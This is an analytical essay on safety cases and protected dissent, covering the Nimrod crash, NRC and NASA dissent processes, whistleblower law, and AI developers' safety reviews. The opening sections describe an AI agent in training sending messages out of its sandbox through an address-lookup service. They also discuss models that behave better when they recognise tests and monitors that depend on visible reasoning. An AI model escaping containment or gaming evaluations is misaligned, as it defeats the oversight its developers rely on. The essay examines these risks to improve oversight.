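Suppose an AI developer is halfway through a reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The model writes and runs its own code inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The developer's safety case for continuing the run might rest on four claims. A critic can look for a *defeater* for each claim, meaning a reason that, if true, would make that step of the argument fail.

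| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not try to cause harm | It behaved well in tests | It recognizes tests and behaves better in them |
| It cannot reach anything outside the sandbox | Attackers, including other AI models, failed to break out | A service that looks up internet addresses still carries messages to the outside |
| Monitors would notice an attempt to escape | They caught nearly all the attempts that staff staged | They depend on reasoning that the model no longer writes down |
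| Staff would stop the run in time | They did so in drills | With a real alarm, they spend hours deciding what to do |

These defeaters are realistic. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used the address-lookup service to send messages out and question an outside chatbot, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run stopped only after two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI had told staff in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it expected them to pause the activity if they could not rule out a real breach within 30 minutes of one of its most serious alerts. OpenAI has since built a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That helps once someone gives the order,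 but it doesn't shorten the time people take to decide.

The monitoring claim is also getting harder to defend. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The three worked on safety at OpenAI until it fired them in October 2026, but they quote one of the company's remaining leaders, who seems to share their worry, calling this kind of monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction."

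Even without a known defeater, small doubts add up. Suppose the argument needs all four claims, the claims are independent, and the developer is 95 percent sure of each. The chance that all four are true is then 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. A reader who sees four "almost certain" claims may not notice the nearly one in five chance that at least one is false.

The developer could reply that the claims back each other up, so that a disaster requires all four to fail. If their failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. But this figure depends heavily on independence. Suppose all the evidence assumes that the model tries as hard in tests as it would when something was at stake. If it doesn't, the model copies that attacked the sandbox may have held back, the staged escapes may have been clumsier than a real one, and the drills may have given staff more time than they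 would really get. If there is a 10 percent chance that this assumption is false, and all four claims fail when it is, the chance that all four are true falls to 0.9 × 81 percent, or about 73 percent. More importantly, the chance that all four fail rises from 1 in 160,000 to about 1 in 10.

These figures illustrate the structure of the argument and don't measure a real risk, because nobody knows how to arrive at the 95 percent. In 2017, NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments. They showed that the methods can produce implausible results, and found little evidence that engineers could trust any of them. The arithmetic still helps a reviewer find the assumption that several claims share, which is the most useful one to check.

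### The Nimrod

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that Britain's Royal Air Force had flown for more than 30 years. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 was on a routine mission over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. About 90 seconds after it finished refueling in midair, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke in another bay. The pilots turned toward Kandahar airfield and the crew carried out their emergency drills, but they had no means of putting out a fire in that part of the aircraft. Six minutes after the first warning, the pilot of a nearby Harrier saw the Nimrod explode. All 14 people on board died.

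Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who later became a judge, spent two years investigating. He described his findings in a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe heated to 400 degrees. Design changes dating back to the 1960s had put fuel and hot pipes close together, and crews grew used to leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. The aircraft later flew harder missions as it aged, while the defense ministry went through cuts and a major reorganization.

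The safety case was the best chance to catch the danger. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recounts how the ministry hired the aircraft's original manufacturers to write it. They took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their base took part, and very few people there knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, when 40 percent of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230, had not been closed off or properly reduced. The manufacturers did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel ran close to very hot pipes. A checklist might well have done better here, because a plain question about fire protection in every such bay would have been hard to answer wrongly.

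People also assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, although by then it was wearing out and doing a different job.

Haddon-Cave found a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. They were long, costly and hard to understand, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Many came from consultants who might never have seen the aircraft and who padded the document to justify their invoices. The writers worked from decades-old design papers and described the aircraft as designed, ignoring its age. They set out to show that it was safe, as the customer wanted, and did not ask what could make it unsafe. Auditors then checked whether the writers had followed the process, and the finished documents sat on shelves where the people who flew and repaired the aircraft couldn't easily read them.

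Cullen had heard similar complaints a few years earlier, when he led the inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A senior railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective." Another witness said that auditors concentrated on paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was any good. Within two decades of Piper Alpha, safety cases had become another form of compliance in two industries, though they were meant to replace compliance with judgment.

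Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases invaluable when people used them properly. He wanted the armed services to write their own, with crews and mechanics playing a major part, and to keep them short, plain and in proportion to the danger. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases," so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, but the ministry did not adopt the new name, and British military rules still call for safety cases.

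The proposal would change the document's content as well as its name. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, had argued that authors should claim that "the risks are controlled," not that the system is safe, and should point out where more work is needed. Authors would then have to list the risks, including unsolved ones, which would no longer undermine the document's conclusion. But a consultant paid to reassure the customer could presumably still do so with a risk case.

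### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

One crash can't show how often safety cases fail, or how many accidents they have prevented. Sujan and colleagues looked for that evidence in six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defense, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. Specialists in each industry reviewed its literature over three months in 2011, two others checked each review, and people from industry and healthcare discussed the results at a workshop. Quick reviews like these can miss studies.

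They found no empirical evidence that regulation based on safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries had adopted safety cases because stating one's reasoning seemed obviously better than leaving it unstated. An official review of British rules for major chemical hazards found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced accident risk. Railway accidents declined after safety cases were introduced in 1994, but they were already declining, and the government was privatizing the industry at the same time. Airliners are among the safest machines in the world, yet manufacturers don't need safety cases to have them certified. The admission is more credible because it came from researchers sympathetic to safety cases, including Kelly, who did much to develop Goal Structuring Notation.

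For the NASA-funded study *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. (Assurance cases include safety cases and similar arguments about security and reliability.) They identified seven benefits that people claim for the method and set out the evidence for and against each. The study is a good guide to how a safety case might help. But people who write such arguments for a living are likely to believe in them, and neither interviews nor a literature survey can measure how many accidents the method prevents.

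Offshore oil is the natural place to look for an effect, because the law there changed all at once. No fire or explosion on a platform in British waters has since killed nearly as many people as Piper Alpha. However, Piper Alpha was the only disaster on that scale in roughly the first 20 years of production. If the yearly chance was 1 in 20 and the new law did nothing to reduce it, there would still be about an 18 percent chance of going 33 years without another. There have also been near misses. In 2012 a well at the Elgin platform leaked gas for more than seven weeks, and all 238 people on board had to leave, though the gas did not ignite.

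Leaks are more frequent than disasters and would make a better measure, but the regulator started its database of them only in October 1992, on Cullen's recommendation, so it has no comparable figures from before the reform. Safety cases were also not the only change. The government had already ordered operators to fit emergency valves to pipelines like those that fed the fire on Piper Alpha. The offshore record is consistent with either a large or a small benefit from safety cases.

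In 2011, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. In her view, hazard analysis is useful because engineers try to show that a system is *unsafe*, while a safety case has them do the opposite. The Nimrod safety case supports her argument. Her objection is to the mindset of the person writing the safety case, so more evidence or a clearer diagram won't answer it.

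Rena Steinzor, a law professor, objected to using the British regime for the American oil industry because American regulators did not have the resources for it. An inspector can use the same checklist at every plant but has to assess a new argument in every safety case, and offshore and chemical plant reports often run to several hundred pages. If nobody has time to check the argument closely, the burden of proof in practice shifts back to the regulator, because the operator's case stands unless the regulator finds the mistake. Sujan and colleagues noted that specialists had put much more work into methods for writing safety cases than for reviewing them, although this had begun to change.

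The aviation comparison is weaker evidence against written arguments than it looks. Regulators have had decades of crashes to learn from, and each one gave them something specific to ask about. A checklist works very well when people already know most of the right questions. When the technology is new or changes quickly, nobody has written those questions yet, and a developer that has to write an argument must at least state what it is relying on.

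### Searching for defeaters

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby tried to answer the charge of confirmation bias in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want anyone writing a safety case to search for defeaters and to keep them in the document, along with what became of each. The writer can stop only when she knows of no credible doubt that would overturn the conclusion.

A reviewer might suggest that messages could leave the sandbox through the address-lookup service. Engineers could resolve this defeater by testing the service and showing that it refuses such requests. If the reviewer is right, they have to close the gap or withdraw the claim. If they find that only a few characters could still get through, they might decide that this is too little to matter and record the remaining doubt with the name of the person who accepted it. Someone who reads the safety case a year later can see which dangers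 people considered and check whether their reasons still hold.

This reverses the author's job in roughly the way Leveson wanted, and it would have suited the Nimrod, whose crews and mechanics could have supplied defeaters from experience. The torpedo plan experiment offers some indirect evidence for it, since engineers who began by assuming failure found more of the problems that the real planners had missed. But nobody seems to have tested whether searching for defeaters makes a safety case more accurate. An author also can't record a defeater that nobody has thought of, and a long table of resolved doubts could falsely reassure people, just as a completed checklist can. Kelly has warned that a safety case needs someone skilled at attacking assumptions as well as someone skilled at constructing the argument, and that the first is often missing.

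### What AI developers argue, and who can refuse

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain, before developing or deploying a system, why it is safe enough. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compared AI safety cases with those in older industries and called the debate "nascent." The three largest American developers have nevertheless adopted versions of the idea.

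OpenAI has the most detailed rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* came out on September 28, 2026, during the pause that followed the escape through the address-lookup service. It says that structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match in AI, because each new level of ability brings behavior nobody has seen before.

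An OpenAI safety case has to cover the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes the procedure for challenging it. Another team member writes a "dissent report", looking for weaknesses in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the team that wants to train the model has to respond. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, OpenAI is to pause every run it affects.

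The guidelines address several of the faults Haddon-Cave listed. OpenAI's own staff write the document, the company has to revisit it when facts change, and objections need an answer. Nemeth's experiments suggest that readers may discount the dissent report because its opposition is assigned, but a single executive whom it persuades can stop the run. The weakness is that all of those executives work for OpenAI, and at least two are responsible for research progress. The guidelines make senior leaders answerable for safety in their performance reviews, which should help, and give internal oversight bodies access to the documents. Still, OpenAI judges its own argument, whereas an offshore operator has to convince an outside regulator.

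OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, explains how the safety argument changes as a model moves toward release. During training, the company does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Staff then start using the model outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Containment can provide little support for the argument at that stage, so OpenAI relies more on alignment tests, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. After public release, it also investigates suspicious users. A model must pass a safety review before each move. According to 日本時事新聞, an internal safety advisory group may examine the decisions, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, and the company will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls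 short.

That order makes sense, but it means the argument depends most on alignment just as the model gains access to valuable systems. Most of the tests that justify this access take place before it is granted, so a model that behaves differently when it notices a test could invalidate the alignment claim when it matters most. OpenAI asks teams to track this behavior in its guidelines. Wang, one of the fired employees, had co-led the safety cases program, so the company lost one of the people best placed to judge whether teams do so properly.

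Anthropic publishes its arguments as risk reports. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes a policy Anthropic adopted in 2025 that called for an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from models pursuing their own goals and explaining how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The first report, published that October, covered sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the model was unlikely to have consistent dangerous goals, and that its limited abilities and the company's safeguards made serious sabotage unlikely even if it did. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR and an internal team that stress-tests such arguments each reviewed the report, and their reviews were published.

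Outside review has exposed weak steps in these arguments without overturning their conclusions. METR's confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 came partly from weeks of public use, which a safety case written before release can't include. METR's review of the report on automated AI research also raised the doubt about the warning threshold. Readers of Anthropic's arguments can therefore see which steps an informed critic doubts, which readers of the Nimrod safety case never could. But METR can only publish its disagreement. Anthropic's leaders still decide whether to withhold a model, and according to the 2025 comparison, high-risk cases go up to the company's board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board.

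Google DeepMind committed to safety case reviews in its Frontier Safety Framework. Before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds, staff must show in detail how they have reduced the risk to a manageable level. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended the practice to some large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. Depending on the case, the decision falls to one or more of three internal councils, which cover AGI safety, responsibility and compliance.

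No reviewer at any of the three companies is publicly known to have rejected a safety case. The closest example is from August 2026, before OpenAI had its guidelines, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment. OpenAI presented this as a company decision, not as a reviewer's rejection of a safety case.

The lack of known rejections is hard to interpret. Reviewers may send weak drafts back until they improve, which would be good but invisible to outsiders, and companies in older industries usually keep their safety cases confidential too. But outsiders would also see no rejections if reviewers approved everything. A developer could resolve this fairly easily by publishing how many safety cases its reviewers had returned or vetoed, and which defeaters had persuaded them.

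## Does protecting dissent bring out risks that formal review misses?

OpenAI's procedure for safety cases asks one team member to write a dissent report. That assignment does little for an engineer on another team who has noticed something odd but hasn't been asked about it. Nemeth's experiments suggest that her sincere objection would make colleagues think harder than an assigned one would, but she has to decide to voice it first. She can stay quiet with no immediate consequences, but might lose a promotion if she speaks up. If her colleagues then fix the problem, nobody will ever know whether she prevented a disaster.

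Protected dissent is meant to change that calculation by requiring an answer to concerns and banning retaliation. Organizations and governments have set it up in four main ways, which differ in who hears the concern and what that person must do in response.

### Four ways to raise a concern

With *recorded dissent*, an employee puts a disagreement in writing and the organization has to reply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two such procedures. In the first, called non-concurrence, someone who helped write or review a draft document explains on a form why she disagrees with it. Her supervisor comments, the manager responsible for the document responds, and the official who signs the document decides whether to change it, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010).

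Once the agency has taken a position, an employee can file a Differing Professional Opinion instead. Under a directive from the NRC (2023), a panel of knowledgeable staff reviews the opinion, a senior manager decides and gives reasons, and the employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, in some cases, to the commissioners. The NRC apparently created this procedure around 1976 because some of its staff had been taking technical concerns to the public.

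*NRC's Decision Making*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes one such dispute. One of a reactor's emergency diesel generators was heavily damaged. The reactor's license allowed it to run for 10 days in that condition, and the owner asked for 21 days and then 62. The NRC agreed, and at least one employee filed a dissent. The panel that heard the dissent had some independence, since the dissenter could nominate one of its members, but it reported to the director of the agency's reactor office, who was less independent and made the final decision.

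NASA calls its version formal dissent. An employee who thinks a decision is bad for the agency, and important enough for higher managers to review, works with the people who disagree to write up the facts. They then take both positions to the next level of management and, if necessary, up to NASA's administrator.

Confidential incident reporting collects accounts of what went wrong from people who might otherwise hide them. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

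The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report such mistakes, but few pilots wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. So in 1976 the FAA had NASA, which has no power over pilots, collect the reports instead. Analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System read each report, remove the names and send out alerts about hazards. A pilot who reports within 10 days can also escape a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. This immunity doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the past five years.

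An *internal hotline* takes anonymous calls or web reports about almost anything, usually through an outside vendor. Company managers or lawyers decide which reports to investigate. The caller seldom has a right to a reasoned answer, so a hotline is the weakest of the four at settling a technical disagreement. It works better for facts that someone can check, such as a forged test record.

Whistleblower law protects people who take information to the government, and sometimes pays them. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a whistleblower whose original information leads to more than $1 million in penalties receives 10 to 30 percent of what the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collects. The SEC has paid out more than $2 billion in these awards. But it pays for evidence that a company broke securities law, so an engineer who thinks a lawful decision is reckless would not qualify.

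### How dissents end at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC has published more about its dissenters than most organizations do. A review panel for the NRC (2002) read the files of all 47 formal dissents the agency had received and processed since 1994, looking for people who deserved recognition. It shortlisted 16 cases, judged three not significant enough, and found that six of the other 13 dissenters had already received adequate recognition. Of the remaining seven, the panel recommended letters of commendation for five and awards for two, whose dissents had "resulted in changed and improved regulatory decisions".

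Senior managers and one union representative judged that about 28 percent of the dissents made a contribution worth honoring. That's a respectable share for a procedure that people use only after ordinary discussion has failed. The panel did not count how many dissents changed a decision, so the number could be more than two, and nobody estimated how much risk any of the changes removed.

Surveys differ on what dissenters think of the process. The NRC (2014) reported that staff had filed 28 Differing Professional Opinions since 2004. It surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said that management had heard their views, seven said that the process had added value to the final decision, and six said that they had received an award. The survey did not include former staff, some of whom may have left because of how the agency treated them.

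Staff who had used non-concurrence were much less happy. In the survey covered by Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), 75 percent said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting, 63 percent felt excluded from work, and 25 percent said that supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32 percent thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The article does not give the number of people surveyed. The poor reviews may have had other causes, but the agency's inspector general substantiated several of the claims. An NRC spokesman pointed out that the head of the risk analysis division had objected to a staff paper that January and still had his job.

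In *Improving NRC's Internal Processes* (Solorio, 2014), the official in charge of the procedure acknowledged the complaints and promised better training for supervisors. Training had been a weakness for years. When the inspector general's auditors interviewed 43 people who had filed, handled or decided non-concurrences, 70 percent misunderstood their own rights or duties. The dissent program that year had a budget of $3,000 and the equivalent of one and a half employees.

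Most employees never file a dissent, so their expectations matter more than the dissenters' experience. In the 2014 report, 15 percent of staff were unwilling to file a Differing Professional Opinion. Another 18 percent worried that it could affect their careers, and 46 percent were unsure. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018), then at UCS, quotes figures from a 2015 survey that he obtained from an internal study. In that survey, 68 percent said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20 percent had heard of someone getting a negative reaction within the past year. He also found that every dissenter who answered a 2016 survey reported negative consequences, but noted that only one dissenter might have answered.

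By these figures, about a third of the staff at an agency that has run a formal dissent procedure since the 1970s were not confident that they could speak safely. The share might be higher without the procedure, but there is no similar agency without one to compare it with. The number of cases doesn't show whether the procedure works either. An internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), concluded that dissents can become more or less frequent for good reasons or bad ones. There may be few dissents because supervisors resolve disagreements early or because people are afraid.

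### Hotlines, lawsuits and fraud

Much larger samples exist for hotlines. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed a hotline vendor's records of nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, a company counted as an active user if more of its employees made reports, the reports had more detail and managers followed up more often.

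Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, found that an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the following three years and 20.4 percent less paid in settlements. According to Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower hotlines a clear return on investment*, more reports were also associated with fewer and smaller government fines. Stubben and Welch interpret a high number of reports as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early.

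This study has the same problem as the studies of bank risk officers. Companies whose managers listen probably have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits, so the hotlines may not be what reduces the lawsuits. Stubben and Welch found that companies with weak governance and weak internal controls used their hotlines less. Companies that were growing quickly did too, which is a bad sign for the fast-growing AI industry. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of tail risk because most of them concern ordinary disputes, and a company could settle harassment complaints promptly while running an unsafe reactor.

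Research on whistleblower law gives better evidence of cause and effect. When the Dodd-Frank Act created new federal rewards for whistleblowers, several states already rewarded people for exposing fraud against the state. Those state laws could cover a company's accounts if a state pension fund owned its shares, so the federal rewards added less at such companies. The accounting researchers Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared them with companies the state laws didn't cover, and found that accounting fraud became less likely at the second group after Dodd-Frank.

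Researchers see only the frauds that someone catches. A whistleblower program could increase the number of frauds detected while reducing the number committed, which would make its deterrent effect look weaker than it is. Pension funds may also choose different kinds of companies. Still, this is good evidence that executives behave better when a subordinate can profit from reporting them. But it concerns people who know they are breaking the law, and an executive who sincerely believes that a machine is safe is not knowingly doing anything wrong.

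No study of this kind exists for confidential incident reporting. The aviation reporting system receives around 100,000 reports a year, and its analysts can point to individual hazards that airports and airlines fixed after an alert. But because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how often a mistake happens, and American flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades.

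### Columbia and Starliner

NASA has tried to make dissent easier after each of its disasters, so its record shows whether a formal channel changes what engineers feel able to say. When the space shuttle Columbia took off on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers who saw the launch film couldn't tell how bad the damage was, so they asked several times, through different routes, for the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The head of the mission management team asked who needed the pictures, found no formal requirement for them, and stopped the effort. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth. The shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died.

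One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, had written an email in which he called the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He cited the NASA posters that told staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He later explained that he hadn't wanted to go over his superiors' heads.

NASA had created an anonymous safety reporting system after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986. It was of little use to Rocha, because his colleagues already knew he wanted the pictures and he needed someone with authority to order them within days. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof, so that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe before they could get the evidence that might prove it. The managers had also seen foam strikes on many earlier flights and had come to think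 of them as damage to repair after landing.

The board wanted engineers independent of the shuttle program's budget and schedule to have authority over technical requirements. NASA gave its engineering and safety staff a separate chain of command and later added formal dissent to its rules. Before a shuttle flight in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both went on record against launching because foam could still come off the tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well, though that proves little about who was right. Unlike in 2003, the person who accepted the risk had heard the objection and had to answer for rejecting it.

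Boeing's Starliner capsule was a harder test. Several of its thrusters failed as it approached the space station with two astronauts aboard in June 2024. For most of the summer, engineers and managers at NASA and Boeing argued about whether the capsule could safely bring the astronauts home. In August NASA decided to return it empty, and the astronauts stayed on the station until a SpaceX capsule brought them back in March 2025.

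The outcome suggests that NASA had learned from Columbia. Engineers who doubted the thrusters said so for weeks, and the agency chose the cautious option although it embarrassed a major contractor. However, a NASA investigation published in February 2026 severely criticized how people had reached that decision. Arguments over the crew's return had turned into unprofessional conduct, and some staff told investigators about shouting in meetings and managers who dismissed unwelcome views. Concern for the program's reputation had also influenced NASA's failure to declare a mishap at the time. Declaring one would have brought in outside investigators much earlier.

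The formal channels probably changed what engineers could say, but two other differences between the missions also helped them. Starliner could stay docked for months while people argued, whereas Columbia was in orbit for 16 days. The Starliner astronauts also had another way home. The people who wanted to bring the crew back in Starliner might have won the argument by shouting if there had been less time and no second capsule.

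### Delay, grievances and secrets

Harrison's review collected more than 400 concerns about the NRC's two dissent procedures. People who filed dissents worried mostly about whether the process worked, while the managers who decided them worried mostly about the time it took.

The NRC was slow to review staff dissent. Non-concurrences took 59 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), and the agency often missed its goal of 135 business days for a Differing Professional Opinion. In March 2026 it cut the targets to 11 to 15 days for non-concurrences and 11 to 21 days for Differing Professional Opinions. Staff now rank each dissent by its importance to safety, check whether the agency has already addressed the issue, and work on nothing else until they finish. Two trial cases averaged seven and a half days. Mike King, the agency's top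 staff official, said that many dissents are not very significant for safety and that reviews will be as thorough as before.

Dissenters also benefit from a fast answer, and with about 10 cases a year or fewer, the old delays came more from low priority than from volume. Ranking the cases is risky because someone has to judge how much an issue matters before anyone has investigated it, and will tend to rely on the accepted view, which the dissenter is disputing. NASA's managers would have given the foam strike a low rank. Letting dissenters contest the ranking and later checking a sample of the low-ranked cases would help.

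Critics also complain that people use these channels to pursue personal grievances. According to a summary of Stubben and Welch by the consultancy Fulcrum Inquiry (2019), 55 percent of hotline reports were classified as human resources issues, such as discrimination and harassment, and only 16 percent as business integrity issues. Government programs also attract prolific filers, with two people submitting more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal year 2024.

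Sorting these reports takes work, but the burden is small compared with that of a disaster, and an employee with a grudge may still be right about a faulty valve. In Stubben and Welch's data, companies with more reports also did better, which would be odd if the reports were mostly noise. Dissenters don't always want more caution. UCS's *Obstruction of Injustice* describes an NRC employee who used the procedure to argue that inspectors had cited a nuclear plant for five violations of requirements that did not exist. A safety regulator needs to hear such objections too, because answering unfounded citations takes time that a plant could spend on real dangers.

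For AI developers, the most serious objection to protecting dissent is that it could expose secrets. Their employees know how to train the most capable models, where the company's security is weak, and which safeguards a model can defeat. If employees could share any of this with anyone by calling it a safety concern, thieves and foreign governments would benefit. But almost every serious concern about a model involves confidential information, so a company that punishes every disclosure can punish almost any dissent.

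Governments have let employees report concerns that involve secrets, but limited who may receive the reports. Since 1998, employees of American intelligence agencies have had a legal way to take urgent concerns about classified programs to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees. The same approach could work for AI if the recipients can keep secrets and understand the reports. Someone must still decide whether an employee has mishandled information. If the employer decides alone, it can use the charge to remove a critic. But an employee who really was careless can also claim retaliation, and outsiders will have trouble telling the two cases apart.

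### What the law offers employees of AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law written to protect people who report dangers from frontier AI models. It forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees for reporting a danger, or to make them sign contracts that prevent such reports. Until 2024, for example, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned.

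The protection applies when an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The second ground covers risk judgment, because an engineer can use it to report a danger even if the company has followed every rule.

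Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give each person who files a report monthly updates, and pass reports and responses to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Starting in 2027, the state's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports, without names.

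The limits are just as important:

- The special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors and most other engineers have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.
- The employee must report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list.
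- A worry that the company is moving too fast is probably not "specific" enough.

The obligation to reply is weaker than the NRC's. The employee gets a monthly update on what the company has done, but nobody has to explain in writing why her technical argument is wrong, and she has no right of appeal.

Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would ban retaliation against people, including contractors, who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or dangers to public safety. Whistleblowers could complain to the Department of Labor and seek reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not make them sign these rights away. The bill had not become law when SB 53 took effect.

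### The dismissals at OpenAI

The first prominent dispute of this kind since SB 53 took effect began around October 1, 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

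The three say that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for putting safety first. Each described the reason they had been given:

- Korbak wrote that the company told him, only in conversation, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. It gave no details of what he had said or when, and "Talking to METR was my job", as he is quoted in Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
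- Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations, and implied that he had leaked company secrets. He denies sharing any. According to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details from material before passing it on.
- Wang wrote that the reason was her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so.

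They also deny being the source of a September news article about whether OpenAI could still monitor its Astra model. In their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, they wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company.

OpenAI disputes almost all of this. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Before the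 three published their letter, a research leader said in an internal memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with their recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company also said it remained committed to outside assessors.

OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three mishandled, who received it, which policies they broke or how its investigators reached their conclusions. Companies often keep such details private for legal reasons and out of fairness to the people involved, but Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to send the three its specific concerns. METR, which knows at least what Korbak told it, declined to comment. The two accounts could both be partly true. OpenAI may have found real violations and pursued them harder because the three were troublesome, or the three may have broken rules while sincerely believing their jobs required it.

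Nothing public suggests that any of them used a protected channel before the dismissals. Even if everything they say is true, SB 53 might not help them much, because it doesn't protect disclosures to METR. They would have a stronger case if they had raised the same concerns with their managers and could show that this contributed to the dismissals.

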